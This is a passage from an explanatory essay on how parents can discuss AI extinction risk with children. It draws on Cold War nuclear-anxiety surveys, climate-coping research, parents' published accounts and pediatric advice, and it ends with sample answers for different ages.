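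Peace educators replied that children already knew. In the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education* (1985), Tony Wagner, president of Educators for Social Responsibility, described the lessons as "civics education for the '80s." The Peace Calendar, a Canadian peace movement publication, argued that nobody could shield children from nuclear anxiety, and that adults could only decide whether children faced it alone. This is a good argument for talking to a child who has heard about the danger, but a much weaker one for talking to a child who hasn't. The publication also carelessly treated the students' early awareness as a reason to speak to children in general, though most students in Mack and Beardslee's survey had not known about the threat by age 12.

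Both sides were partly right. Bachman's surveys and the Finnish one make it very unlikely that researchers invented the fear, and students mostly traced what they knew to television, newspapers and school. But adults also produce the news and teach the lessons, and experiments show that children can learn fear from a parent, so Adelson and Finn's suspicion was reasonable. Their critics' talk of "denial" made the dispute harder to settle. Some antinuclear writers treated a frightened child as evidence of harm and a calm child as someone blocking out reality, so no child could count as evidence against their theory. A parent who is frightened of AI could make the same mistake by assuming that a 9-year-old who seems unconcerned is in denial.

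### What happened in families that talked?

John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor's California survey came closest to asking about conversations at home. Half the students had never talked with their parents about nuclear war, and another 39% had done so only a few times. The most worried students had talked with their parents more often than the rest. They also scored better on self-esteem and adjustment and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. The researchers found the same pattern in a second group of 250 students.

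Talking may have helped the children, but confident children may also find it easier to raise hard subjects, and a family that discusses nuclear war probably discusses many other things. Worry may also have led to the conversations or resulted from them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have had to assign some parents to talk and others not to, as a later trial did when it taught mothers how to discuss terrorism news. Nobody seems to have done this for nuclear war.

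Among the Toronto students, a lack of fear may not always have been a good sign. Those who felt afraid every day thought more about their own futures and believed more strongly that they could influence politics. Those who reported no fear included the students who felt most helpless and had the least interest in planning ahead. Some of them may have been avoiding the subject because they saw nothing they could do. Others may have been unhappy and not thought much about anything in the future, including nuclear war.

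For *No Reason to Talk About It* (1987), psychotherapists David Greenwald and Steven Zeitlin interviewed 25 families from various ethnic and economic backgrounds about the nuclear threat. According to Kirkus Reviews' review of the book (1987), they found that children, parents and grandparents all felt isolated and helpless, and that adults usually didn't want to discuss the subject. Greenwald and Zeitlin concluded that parents can do a lot to reassure children without guaranteeing their safety. Some children were reassured just by learning that the whole family shared their concern. In a book from the same year, Phyllis La Farge, an editor at Parents magazine, similarly concluded that children from open and supportive families coped better, according to Kirkus Reviews (1987).

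These books show how a conversation can help, but not how often it does. Twenty-five families is a small sample, and parents who agree to discuss nuclear war with a therapist are unlikely to be the ones most determined to avoid the subject. Greenwald and Zeitlin also encouraged openness as a remedy for public apathy, so their aim was political as well as therapeutic. Those aims could conflict, because a conversation that makes a child a more engaged citizen might also make the child sleep worse.

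In 1983, Eric Chivian and colleagues surveyed 293 young people at two Soviet summer camps. They had learned about nuclear war earlier than American students, knew more about it and discussed it more at home. They were also more worried, with almost 90% finding the prospect disturbing or very disturbing, and more pessimistic about surviving a war. Yet 75% of them thought that people could prevent one, compared with 25% of the Americans. That hope may not have come from family conversation. Nearly all of these children had attended official peace education, and one of the camps was for outstanding pupils, so many may have been repeating what Soviet adults expected them to say.

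### Why did parents say so little?

Some parents probably thought they were protecting their children, and some couldn't bear the subject themselves. The psychologist Breznitz (1986), in *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age*, speculates that ordinary family arguments also played a part. In his account, a teenager who believes the world will end soon has an excuse to live for today. His parents play down the danger so that he'll do his homework, and after that neither side can discuss it honestly. In the Toronto survey, 24% of students did say the nuclear threat made them want, at least to some extent, to enjoy the present and stop thinking about the future.

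Children could also misread the silence. In a Swedish survey of 917 teenagers aged 13 to 15, 42% chose nuclear war as their greatest worry, and 63% seldom or never talked to anyone about their worries. Only 17% thought adults were very worried, while 46% thought adults were hardly concerned. Some of those adults may have been as frightened as their children and said nothing to avoid alarming them.

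Quick reassurance could also leave children with questions. Time retold a conversation that Charles Allbright, a newspaper columnist in Little Rock, had with his six-year-old daughter while Nikita Khrushchev led the Soviet Union. A friend's father had said that "Krewship" was going to blow up their houses. Allbright told her to pass on his assurance that nobody would. She asked, "why do we have the drills?" She had noticed that adults were preparing for something her father said would not happen, and his denial didn't explain why.

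By the 1980s parents were getting more advice, but much of it lacked detail. Before ABC showed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, the National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch without an adult. Powell, who recounts this in a University of Chicago thesis, puts the audience at 100 million. The advisory was a sensible precaution, but it left parents to work out what to say afterward. A parents' guide from the period, *Talking to Children About Nuclear War*, told them to listen, answer only what the child had asked and tell the truth. Kirkus Reviews criticized the book for including almost nothing on the actual words to use.

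### Did the fear do lasting harm?

When Beardslee reviewed the research in 1986, nobody had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious mental illness in children, and no large study had tried to. Most surveys had questioned young people only once. The best attempt at a follow-up came from Finland.

*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) is based on a survey of 1,518 high school students in Helsinki and Jyväskylä in the weeks before the Gulf War broke out in January 1991. The students, whose average age was nearly 17, were asked how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Slightly under half agreed to give their names for a follow-up, and 92% of those eligible replied in 1995. The researchers excluded 23 people who had already used mental health services by 1991 and analyzed the answers of 626.

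At follow-up, each person completed the General Health Questionnaire, a standard screening test for recent strain, low mood, anxious sleeplessness and trouble coping. A score of 5 or more indicated a probable common mental disorder, though the test can't diagnose one. Of those who had never feared nuclear war in 1990, 24% reached that score, compared with 32% of those who had feared it less than once a week and 42% of those who had feared it weekly or more.

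Poikolainen and colleagues then adjusted for the students' general tendency to be anxious and for what they called immature defenses, such as denial and blaming others. The odds of a high score were still about twice as great for students who had been afraid every week as for those who had never been afraid. For those who had been afraid less often, the difference could have been due to chance. Twice the odds is less than twice the risk, as the unadjusted figures of 42% and 24% show, but the gap was still noticeable four or five years later.

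The fear came first, so it could have caused the later distress, but it could also have been an early sign of a vulnerability that would have surfaced anyway. The researchers leave both possibilities open. General anxiety was a stronger predictor than nuclear fear. The most anxious students had more than four times the odds of a high score, compared with the least anxious. A few questions can't capture a teenager's whole temperament, so some of the apparent effect of nuclear fear may still be due to general anxiety. Two more recent surveys can't settle whether the fear causes distress, because each questioned people only once. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, found that adults who feared nuclear war were more likely to have probable depression, and *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports a similar link among Czech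 university students.

The Finnish researchers asked whether each student had someone important with whom to discuss personal problems, but not whether parents had talked about nuclear war. Having such a person made almost no difference to the student's later score. This is a poor test of family conversation, since the person could have been a friend and the problems could have been anything. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that having someone to talk to is enough to protect a frightened teenager.

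It also seems to contradict the California survey, in which the most worried students were doing better than the rest, but both results could be true. A teenager who rates nuclear war as a serious worry when a researcher asks may be thoughtful and well informed, while one who feels afraid of it several times a week may be struggling. For a parent, whether a child thinks AI is dangerous probably matters less than how often she feels afraid and whether she can still sleep, see friends and do her schoolwork.

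### Three ways young people cope with climate change

Research on climate change better explains how young people cope with a fear they can't remove. Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, distinguishes three kinds of coping. In problem-focused coping, a young person tries to reduce the threat, for instance by learning how to cut emissions or persuading her family to drive less. In meaning-focused coping, she accepts that the threat is real but finds reasons for hope, such as the number of people who now take it seriously. In avoidant coping, she ignores the threat, decides that people exaggerate it, or tells herself that it only affects others.

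In a 2012 study of 293 Swedish 12-year-olds, Ojala found that children who relied more on problem-focused coping were more engaged with the environment but also had more negative feelings in everyday life. A 12-year-old can do very little about the climate, so a child who treats it as her problem to solve will keep failing. Children who used more meaning-focused coping were more optimistic and more satisfied with their lives. Among children who tried hard to solve the problem, those who also found hope in it had fewer negative feelings. Adults often recommend action to worried children, but these findings suggest that action alone may be a poor remedy.

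Breznitz had made a similar distinction about nuclear war. People in denial shut out bad news, whereas people with what he called mature hope know about the danger and still look for whatever is good in the situation. He also thought that adults who could no longer deny the danger often told themselves that nothing they did would matter. If he was right, more frightening facts would only push them further into denial.

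In a 2019 study, Ojala and Hans Bengtsson asked 705 Swedish high school students how they coped with climate change and how their parents and friends talked about it. Students who described these conversations as supportive and focused on solutions used more problem-focused and meaning-focused coping. Those who described them as gloomy or dismissive were more likely to play down the threat. A teenager can stop thinking about a danger either because her father says it is nonsense or because he makes it sound hopeless.

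This study is closer to what parents need than the nuclear surveys, because it covers how parents talk and not only whether they do. But the same students described both their parents and themselves at a single point in time, so a hopeful girl may remember her parents as more supportive than they were. The students were also nearly adults, so the results can't show what a parent should say to a 6-year-old.

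The best-known climate survey is much larger but less useful to parents. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Finland and the United States. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. Three quarters found the future frightening, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. Nearly half of those who had tried to talk to others about climate change felt ignored or dismissed.

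Adelson and Finn would have objected to this survey too. Respondents came from online panels, and they could accept or reject only negative thoughts about the future. Some of those who chose "humanity is doomed" may have meant only that things look bad. But the researchers also asked directly how worried people were, and those answers are harder to explain by the wording. The finding about dismissal is the most useful for parents, although it covers friends, teachers and strangers as well as families.

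### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Because experts disagree about AI, avoidance is harder to recognize than it is with climate change. A 15-year-old who decides that people exaggerate the danger of extinction would count as avoidant on Ojala's scale, but some people who know the technology well agree with her. Her parents would have to find out whether she had thought about it or just wanted the conversation to end. Parents also had to talk to children about nuclear war without knowing which experts were right. Beardslee describes intense conflict among experts, including over what a large nuclear war would do.

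The harm from AI is also harder to see. Children in the 1980s could look at photographs of Hiroshima, and today's children have seen wildfire smoke or a flooded street, but the AI they know helps with homework and makes silly pictures. Many children will find it hard to be frightened of that, which is a good reason for caution before giving them something worse to imagine. A child who does become frightened can't look outside to check whether the danger is near, and she may start to see signs of it whenever a chatbot gives a strange answer.

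Families can do less about AI than about climate change or nuclear war. Parents worried about the climate can give a child small jobs related to the problem, like turning off lights or planting a tree. Fewer such jobs existed for nuclear war, though families could write letters and join marches. Adults can lobby politicians about AI, as some of the mothers in CNN's report have done, but no household chore makes superintelligence safer. If Ojala's findings carry over to AI, this makes meaning-focused coping more important. For example, a parent can truthfully say that researchers are working on the problem.

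How soon a danger might come also affects what comfort a parent can honestly offer. Nuclear war could have started at any time, but the threat lasted for decades and most of the children in these surveys grew up. Parents can mention that, as long as they don't present it as proof that AI will turn out well too. Climate change happens slowly enough for a 10-year-old to imagine becoming an engineer who helps. A parent who agrees with Evan Hubinger that AI could kill everyone within a decade can't honestly comfort the same child by saying she will have time to fix it when she grows up.

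## What do parents who take the danger seriously tell their own children?

A few parents who think AI could kill everyone have written about what they tell their own children. The fullest accounts come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, and Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston. Both are willing to discuss the danger with their children but don't want it to take up much of their childhoods. Their accounts are direct evidence because they are about AI itself. But both wrote before September 2026, and at that time a child was much less likely to hear about AI extinction from a friend or on television.

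### Not hiding the danger, but not announcing it

In March 2023 Mowshowitz published *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, a Q&A for readers frightened by AI. One question was whether parents should tell their children there is a substantial chance they won't get to grow up. Mowshowitz wrote that he "would not (and will not)" hide this from his own children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he thought that sitting them down to discuss it, as parents do with drugs, would distress them "to no purpose." He didn't describe any conversation he had already had with them.

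Mowshowitz thought that if people built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people can) reasonably soon, it would very likely wipe out everything of value. He was less sure that anyone would build it that soon. He still thinks parents shouldn't bring up the danger unless a child asks, and that they shouldn't lie about it.

He gave a similar answer about adults. If his grandmother asked him on her deathbed whether there was a heaven, he wouldn't lie, but he thought it would be cruel to raise the subject if she hadn't asked and it wasn't affecting her decisions. He would also consider whether the person would want to know. These conditions fit a 4-year-old better than a 16-year-old, who is already making plans that the danger could affect.

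Half of the California students surveyed in 1983 had never discussed nuclear war with their parents, though most of those parents probably weren't hiding anything. A parent who treats the danger from AI the way those parents treated nuclear war could sincerely intend to be open about it and still never bring it up.

One reader of the advice asked how and when Mowshowitz would tell his children, and said nobody seemed to have a concrete policy. The complaint is reasonable, because a parent who has decided not to hide the danger still has to decide whether to lower his voice when a 7-year-old walks in. Mowshowitz may not control the timing for long, since his newsletter is public and his children can read his views on their chances as soon as they are old enough to search for his name.

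### What Wise's children have heard

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise (2024) writes that she usually pictures her children going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones." She finds the alternatives harder to imagine, including AI killing or incapacitating many people, a chaotic period of wars and pandemics, and a utopia in which nobody lacks anything. The essay reached well beyond people who follow AI closely. In *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, published in New York magazine, Wallace (2025) credited it with putting into words "a new kind of parenting anxiety."

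Wise begins her section "What we say to them" with "Not a lot." One daughter became interested in human extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has talked occasionally about the risk from AI and somewhat more about the risk from pandemics, but Wise thinks her children can't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they had just lived through. They seem more worried about climate change and the loss of panda habitats, because they have heard more about those from people outside the family.

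In 2024, Wise was able to say little about AI partly because hardly anyone else was talking to her children about it. Since September 2026, local television stations' websites have covered the possibility of human extinction from AI, and a child may come home talking about it, much as Wise's children did about pandas. Parents who follow her example today have less control over how their children first hear about it.

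"Not a lot" still includes some discussion of the danger. While considering whether it was fair to have children at all, Wise and her husband asked their older children what they thought, which meant revealing that humans might not last. The children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Their answer is encouraging, but most children would find it hard to give any other answer to the parents who decided to have them.

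An online comment describes another exchange. It is almost certainly by Wise, because it mentions the same daughter looking for asteroids. An eight-year-old asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. The father said "Definitely not," because if you're alive, humans aren't extinct yet, and the child replied, "That doesn't make me feel better."

The father's answer is true, and some families would find it funny. But "definitely not" sounds like a forecast, and the child has to ask why to learn that it depends on the meaning of "extinct." The child presumably wanted to know whether something terrible was going to happen. An eight-year-old saw through the answer at once, and parents who hope to stay technically honest through clever wording may find that their children do too.

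### School, travel and the fear of being a crackpot

Many of these parents' decisions are about how to live, and their children will probably learn more from those decisions than from an occasional conversation. Wise compares parents today to those who trained their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers in 1750, before factories replaced those trades. The comparison supports caution as well as alarm, because the change was slow enough that a parent who stopped teaching blacksmithing in 1750 would have made a mistake.

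Wise also knows that many groups in history have wrongly expected the world to end. She doesn't want to be "a crackpot who fails to prepare my children" for a fairly normal future. She writes that she may be wrong about what AI will do, or only about the timing.

One of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A girl who learns long division before AI kills everyone has lost some time, but a girl whose parents take her out of school will reach adulthood without an education if nothing happens. Wise also suspects that in many of the stranger futures, nothing parents do now will make much difference. A parent can therefore think catastrophe quite likely and still have good reason to plan for a future without it.

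In *Why we're still doing normal school*, Wise returns to the subject when her oldest child is 11. She finds it "pretty absurd" that schools are preparing children for something like 2019, but she still uses them, mostly for ordinary reasons. One is that the other children are there. During the pandemic, one of her daughters was assigned to draw things she loved for first grade and drew her classmates as little heads on a screen, which Wise found very sad. Homeschooling would also require Wise or her husband to give up work they value, and one of her children much prefers schoolwork to learning with her mother.

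She then lists things that might be worth having even if AI does most jobs, including friendship, handling conflict, managing one's emotions, telling reliable information from unreliable, cooking, music and exercise. The list would also suit a family that had never heard of superintelligence, and she allows that the world may not change much. A parent who would rather not explain her reasons can encourage all of these without giving a frightening explanation.

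Wise is trying to be "more grasshopper, less ant," after the fable in which the ant stores food for winter while the grasshopper enjoys the summer. For her family that means more hugs, fun and travel, even when the children miss school. None of this would do much harm if she turned out to be wrong. One reader thought it was good advice for people who already spend a lot of time thinking about the long term, and bad advice for everyone else.

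Mowshowitz also approves of small changes of this kind, but warns against living as though there were no tomorrow, which he thinks is fun for a day or perhaps a month and then begins to feel empty. He recalls that nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military, didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live that long. Given how close the Cold War came to disaster, he doesn't think they were necessarily crazy. But the war never came, and they grew old without the savings. His motto is "Normal Life is Worth Living," and he applies it even to people who think the end is probably near.

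Other parents prepare for disaster in ways a child could hardly miss. One reader of Wise's essay advised families to consider solar power and water storage, and calculated that $100 of rice and beans with a bottle of multivitamins could feed a family for months. Such supplies may be sensible in case of storms and power cuts, but a child who finds sacks of rice in the basement will ask what they are for, as Charles Allbright's daughter asked about the drills at her school. Parents who plan to say little about AI should have a truthful answer ready.

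Wise ends with a passage that C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 about the atomic bomb. Lewis hoped that if the bomb came, it would find people working, listening to music and bathing the children, instead of huddling together like frightened sheep. Wise finds this useful, though she thinks it neglects the duty to prevent the disaster. One reader suspected that many survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would call it oversimplified or wrong. That objection has some force if the passage is meant as advice for adults. But an 8-year-old can't prevent anything, and most child psychologists would probably recommend something close to Lewis's list of ordinary activities.

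### A question other parents couldn't answer

Wise also posted her essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI and extinction for many years. Even there, a parent with a three-month-old daughter listed, among the field's open questions, how to keep a child mentally well while admitting "that you think imminent extinction is likely."

That parent also said they strongly wanted to give their new daughter a good world to live in but felt unable to ensure it, and that they hadn't expected this to weigh so heavily. Molly Kinder and other mothers described the same feeling to CNN two years later. This parent had known the arguments about AI long before the baby was born, but that doesn't seem to have made the feeling easier to bear.

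The most concrete suggestion came in reply to the reader who had asked Mowshowitz how and when he would tell his children. Someone without children pointed out that every child learns about death and many have grown up with the threat of nuclear or ordinary war. The parent who is probably Wise then wrote that she hadn't had this conversation because her children hadn't asked. She thought young children mainly mind the prospect of dying and being separated from people they love. They might care less that everyone else would die too, and might even find some comfort in everyone dying together. In her experience, learning about death in general had led to some tears at bedtime and few other obvious effects.

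The first part of this agrees with the nuclear surveys, in which losing a parent was the greater worry. The idea that dying together might be a comfort is much more doubtful, because it is an adult's guess about what a child would feel. A child could just as easily picture watching her parents die. A parent could keep the idea in mind for a child who thinks of it herself, but it would be strange to offer it to a child who hasn't.

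Other discussions on the forum are about whether to have children at all. One commenter had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field, and was expecting a child that year. Another had decided against a second child after raising their estimate of the odds of advanced AI arriving by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%. They also thought a second child would interfere with work on reducing the risk.

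Someone started the discussion by worrying that a child's happiness would be "fundamentally false" if the child had no future. The future parent objected strongly, and the parent of a toddler remembered being happy as a child because of books and games, without thinking about the future. They are very likely right about small children, who have little sense of even the next week. A 16-year-old's happiness depends much more on what he expects to happen next, so parents of teenagers can take less comfort from this argument.

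Some people on the forum also keep quiet around other adults. One man hoped to have children but tried not to mention AI in front of his girlfriend, who had become very anxious while listening to a podcast about it. If they have children, they will have to agree on what to tell them about AI, though they have never been able to discuss it with each other.

### What people who build AI say at home

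People in the AI industry who publish accounts of parenting mostly write about subjects other than catastrophe. An OpenAI employee, for example, wrote an article for the parenting website HoneyKids Asia about raising her two-year-old son. People sometimes ask her whether they should worry, and whether AI will make children less creative or school too easy. She considers these fair questions and thinks parents are right to care about safety, privacy, screen time and whether children still learn to think for themselves. Her son is too young for a conversation about extinction anyway.

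Xu's *Raising Kids in the Age of AI* discusses a Wall Street Journal article on what AI executives tell their own children about future jobs. Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, recommended flexibility, experimentation and critical thinking, which she said children develop by "doing things that are hard." This is good advice for a changing job market, but it wouldn't help if AI killed everyone. The executives were answering a question about jobs, so their answers don't show whether they talk to their children about catastrophe, or what they would say if a child asked.

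Zieminski, a parent who manages AI products, says that working on the technology gives "responsibility, not certainty." Zieminski feels unusually well placed to protect children from AI's bad effects, but can't say with confidence what the future will look like. If that is typical, parents who work at AI companies can explain the technology to their children better than most parents can, but may know little more about whether everyone will be all right.

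Working in AI could make a child's questions about the danger harder for a parent to answer. A 13-year-old who reads that AI could kill everyone may ask his mother why she helps to build it. Some researchers can give the serious answer that they are trying to make the technology safe. Others think the danger is exaggerated and can tell their children that. The question is hardest for parents who are privately worried but stay for other reasons, since an honest answer would have to include those reasons.

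### Telling children what goes right

Other writers want parents to spend less time on the danger. On 22 September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, TIME published *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, an essay by two investors, Karnal and Kreiter (2026). They warned that people could become so absorbed in what might go wrong that they "stop paying attention to what is beginning to go right." A parent can accept this and still take the danger seriously, because their warning is about where people direct their attention.

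Alex Karnal and Brian Kreiter also have money at stake. They founded Braidwell, an investment firm that has made AI central to its strategy, Reuters reported (Sen, 2026). Its main fund held about $3.1 billion at the end of 2025 and gained 28% before fees that year. The firm has backed companies that use AI to run experiments and design medicines, and Kreiter expected 2026 to bring "incredible opportunities" where AI meets biology. Investors in such companies benefit when the public feels hopeful about AI.

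That is a reason to check their claims rather than dismiss them. People who finance AI medicine may well know more than most parents about what is going right in it, and Anthropic's staff faced a similar suspicion when they warned of extinction. A more important problem is that good news about medicine is weak evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence, since AI could help cure a child's disease and still be dangerous ten years later.

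The effect of good news on a frightened child probably depends on whether her question has been answered first. Suppose a 10-year-old asks her father whether AI could kill everyone. If he tells her that some experts think it could, that others disagree, and that AI is also helping scientists find medicines, the news about medicines may support the meaning-focused coping that Maria Ojala describes. If he mentions only the medicines, he leaves her question unanswered.

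A similar choice arises in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (2026), an opinion article by Jack Bernard and Pam McNall in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. They want schools and parents to help children feel at ease with AI, yet they begin with Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race." Almost any parent can reasonably help a child feel at ease with a homework chatbot, but a parent who believes Hawking can't honestly encourage the same ease about superintelligence. That parent can still help the child feel safe at home.

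Parents who disagree about the danger can still raise their children in much the same way, and the disagreement would become obvious only when a child asked what they believed. One parent who replied to Wise's essay doubted that AI would bring great changes soon, partly because an invasion of Taiwan could disrupt the supply of computer chips and delay AI by years. This parent had decided to change almost nothing, keeping the children in school and away from ChatGPT and image generators, but no longer asked them what they wanted to be when they grew up. Wise is more worried, but her children also go to the local school and she isn't hurrying to introduce them to AI.

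### Few accounts, and hardly any from children

Parents who publish essays about AI and their children are unusual in that they follow the subject closely, are comfortable with speculation and don't mind discussing their families in public. Parents whose conversations went badly have good reasons not to write about them, including their child's privacy. Calm outcomes like the ones Wise describes may therefore be more common in published essays than in families generally.

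We know the children's reactions only from what their parents chose to repeat. The asteroid-watching girl Wise describes didn't seem disturbed to her mother, but parents can misjudge how worried their children are, just as many Swedish teenagers in the 1980s thought the adults around them hardly worried about nuclear war. Finding out how the children feel would require asking them, preferably without their parents present.

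Teenagers are almost entirely missing from these accounts. Wise's oldest child was 11 when she wrote about school, and the OpenAI employee's son was two. One father who commented on Wise's essay had four sons aged 12 to 20, but he wrote about how much time they spent at the computer and what careers it might lead to. He didn't mention whether they had ever discussed extinction, though his sons were old enough to understand the argument and make plans because of it.

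## What can a parent say when a child asks whether AI will kill everyone?

A child who asks whether AI will kill everyone may have seen a news clip, lost an argument at school or watched a film about robots. Pediatricians and psychologists advise parents to find out what prompted a frightening question, answer it briefly and truthfully, and then help the child return to normal activities. They developed this advice for shootings, terrorist attacks and disasters. Nobody seems to have tested it on questions about AI, so nearly all the evidence comes from those other events.

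### Most advice on children and AI is about chatbots

Parents who look for help in talking to children about AI will mostly find advice on using AI products, not on extinction. In PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026), about 47% of children aged 9 to 12 said a parent had never given them an AI safety talk, meaning one about using AI products safely. PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026), from early October, is about young children and AI products, although the extinction warnings had been in the news for weeks. WBHM's *Why parents need to talk to their teens about AI* covers homework, household rules and teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend. In it Marc Watkins, who studies AI and education at the University of Mississippi, recommends starting the conversation in elementary school. That makes sense for chatbots, which most children will use, but he wasn't suggesting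 that parents discuss extinction with children that young.

Some psychologists know about the larger danger but deliberately leave it out of their advice. One wrote in a column for the parenting website ParentMap that the warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of AI, were enough to make any parent or psychologist "slightly terrified." The column then turns to what teenagers are doing with chatbots in their bedrooms. That choice is defensible because about three quarters of American teenagers have tried a chatbot as a companion, but it doesn't help a parent whose child has just asked about doomsday.

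The closest thing to direct professional advice is ParentMap's *My Daughter Is Scared of the Future. So Am I* (2026), in which a parent asks the site's psychologist, Dr. Laura, about a 12-year-old who worries a lot about climate change, AI and the future. The reply is one clinician's opinion and doesn't mention extinction by AI, but it deals with the same difficulty of taking a child's fear seriously without adding to it.

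### What to do, and in what order

In *How to Talk With Kids About Tragedies & Other Traumatic News Events*, the American Academy of Pediatrics' guide for parents, the pediatrician David Schonfeld advises parents to start by asking what a child of any age has already heard. "What made you think of that?" is usually enough. The answer lets a parent correct mistakes and avoid telling the child more than she already knew. Otherwise, a father who hears the word "AI" might start explaining superintelligence to a daughter who had only seen a cartoon.

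She then needs an answer to her question. HealthDay's *Health Tip* summarizes the Academy's advice as giving basic details without graphic descriptions, so a parent can leave out engineered viruses and Nick Bostrom's paperclips until she asks about them. Changing the subject is riskier once a child has asked. The psychologist Jonathan Comer told HuffPost that avoiding a difficult event suggests to children that it is "too scary" to talk about. His team found that children whose parents avoided discussing the Boston Marathon bombing had more psychological difficulties in the following months. The avoidance may not have caused those difficulties, because the families may have differed in other ways, such as how badly the attack had shaken the parents.

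A truthful answer includes saying that nobody knows. A child will soon meet someone who contradicts her parents, and that will be easier to understand if she already knows that experts disagree. But "nobody knows" sounds alarming by itself. The ParentMap psychologist suggests telling the child that "sitting with uncertainty is really hard" and that the parent has faith she can do it. Parents can also say what they do know, such as that nothing like this is happening now.

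Next, parents can say who is working on the problem. The National Child Traumatic Stress Network's *Tips for Parents on Media Coverage*, written after a stabbing, recommends telling children that many people and organizations are helping, so that they know adults are taking action. Parents have to be more careful about what they claim when the subject is AI. An ambulance crew knows how to treat a wound, but Anthropic, by Evan Hubinger's account, still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Parents can truthfully say "Lots of people are working to make AI safe," but many of those people wouldn't claim to have it under control. Mentioning them also helps the child understand that adults are responsible for solving the problem.

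Having something to do can keep a worried child from feeling helpless. The ParentMap psychologist says the activity needn't match the scale of the problem, and suggests a park cleanup or a letter to a member of Congress. It should be small enough for the child to finish, because the 12-year-olds in Maria Ojala's study who focused most on solving climate change also felt worse. For a younger child, Watkins recommends *Quick, Draw!*, a Google game in which a computer guesses what the player is drawing. Seeing the computer guess wrong may make AI less mysterious to the child, though it won't show that superintelligence would be safe.

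The ParentMap psychologist recommends ending the conversation after about twenty minutes, then taking a walk or doing something else that uses the body or hands. This is meant to prevent co-rumination, in which two people go over a worry again and again and make each other feel worse. In one case from the psychologist's practice, a mother and her 12-year-old son talked for an hour about the warming oceans, looked things up and got sad together. She thought it was one of their best conversations, but it began their worst three months. Both had always been prone to anxiety, so other families might have been fine. Research on mothers and adolescents has linked co-rumination to closer relationships as well as to more anxiety and depression, which is why parents find it hard to notice. The twenty-minute limit is a clinician's rule of thumb, and two minutes may be enough for a 4-year-old.

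A few days later, the parent can ask once whether the child has thought about it any more. Children often think of the important question after the conversation is over, and bringing the subject up again shows that it isn't forbidden. If the child shrugs, the parent can leave it there, because asking every evening would suggest that the child ought to be worried.

### A trial that coached mothers

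One experiment tested whether parents can learn to have this kind of conversation. Comer, Furr and colleagues (2008), in *Children and Terrorism-Related News*, randomly assigned 90 children aged 7 to 13 and their mothers to two groups. Mothers in one group received training, and those in the other discussed the news as they normally would. Each pair watched a television news clip about the risk of future terrorism and then talked about it. The researchers measured how threatened and anxious mothers and children felt before the clip, just after it and after the conversation.

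According to Becker-Blease in *Media Coverage of Traumatic Events*, the training taught mothers to monitor their own anxiety, to talk about how unlikely an attack was to affect their child personally, and to reward thoughts that showed healthy coping.

The clip left children feeling more threatened and more anxious. Children whose mothers had been trained saw less threat than other children, both just after the clip and after the conversation. The trained mothers also saw less threat than the untrained mothers, and felt less anxious. Comer and colleagues report no such difference in the children's anxiety, so the training may have changed what children believed more than how they felt.

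The two groups of children differed before the conversation began, so the mothers' behavior while they watched may have mattered as much as anything they said afterward. This is a reason for parents to control their own fear.

Comer and colleagues assigned the families at random, so their trial is better evidence than the nuclear surveys of the 1980s. But they measured the effects of one clip on one occasion, so the trial can't show whether a child slept better a month later. They also compared trained conversation with ordinary conversation, so it can't show whether talking is better than silence.

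The lesson about probability is also harder to apply to AI. Mothers could truthfully say that terrorists were very unlikely to attack their own child. A parent who thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely can say something similar, but one who puts the risk at 10% can't. Neither parent can offer the comfort that it will probably happen to somebody else, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would kill the child too. The more worried parent can still use the rest of the training by staying calm and praising a child who copes well, for example by saying, "You asked a hard question and then went back to your book."

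### The same question at four, eight, twelve and sixteen

The sample answers in this part show how parents might apply the advice. Nobody has tested them, and parents should change the words to suit the child. Each age has one version for parents who think the danger is small and another for parents who think it is large.

#### Four

A four-year-old who asks "Will the robots kill everybody?" probably wants to know whether she and her parents are safe. HIPRC's *How to Talk to your Child*, which draws on the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice, recommends telling preschoolers that they are safe. Whatever her father thinks about AI, he can truthfully say, "No robots are coming to get us. You're safe, and I'm right here." If he thinks the danger is small, he can begin with "No, I don't think so." If he thinks it is large, he can leave that out, and she probably won't notice. "Not tonight"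 is a worse answer because, although accurate, it may make her wonder about tomorrow.

If she asks "Do you promise?", he can promise something he controls. Either father can say, "I promise I'll look after you. Which pajamas do you want?" The question about pajamas is meant to end the conversation, because explaining AI further would only give her more to fear.

#### Eight

Suppose a boy says a classmate told him AI will kill everyone. A mother who thinks the danger is small might answer, "I don't think it will. Some scientists worry that very powerful AI could get out of control one day. Others think they're wrong, and so do I." A mother who thinks the danger is large might say, "Some scientists think that could happen one day, and others think it won't. Nobody knows for sure. It isn't happening now, and lots of people are working to keep AI safe." She leaves out her own opinion, which he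 didn't ask for. If he does ask, she can say she worries about it sometimes and is glad people are working on it.

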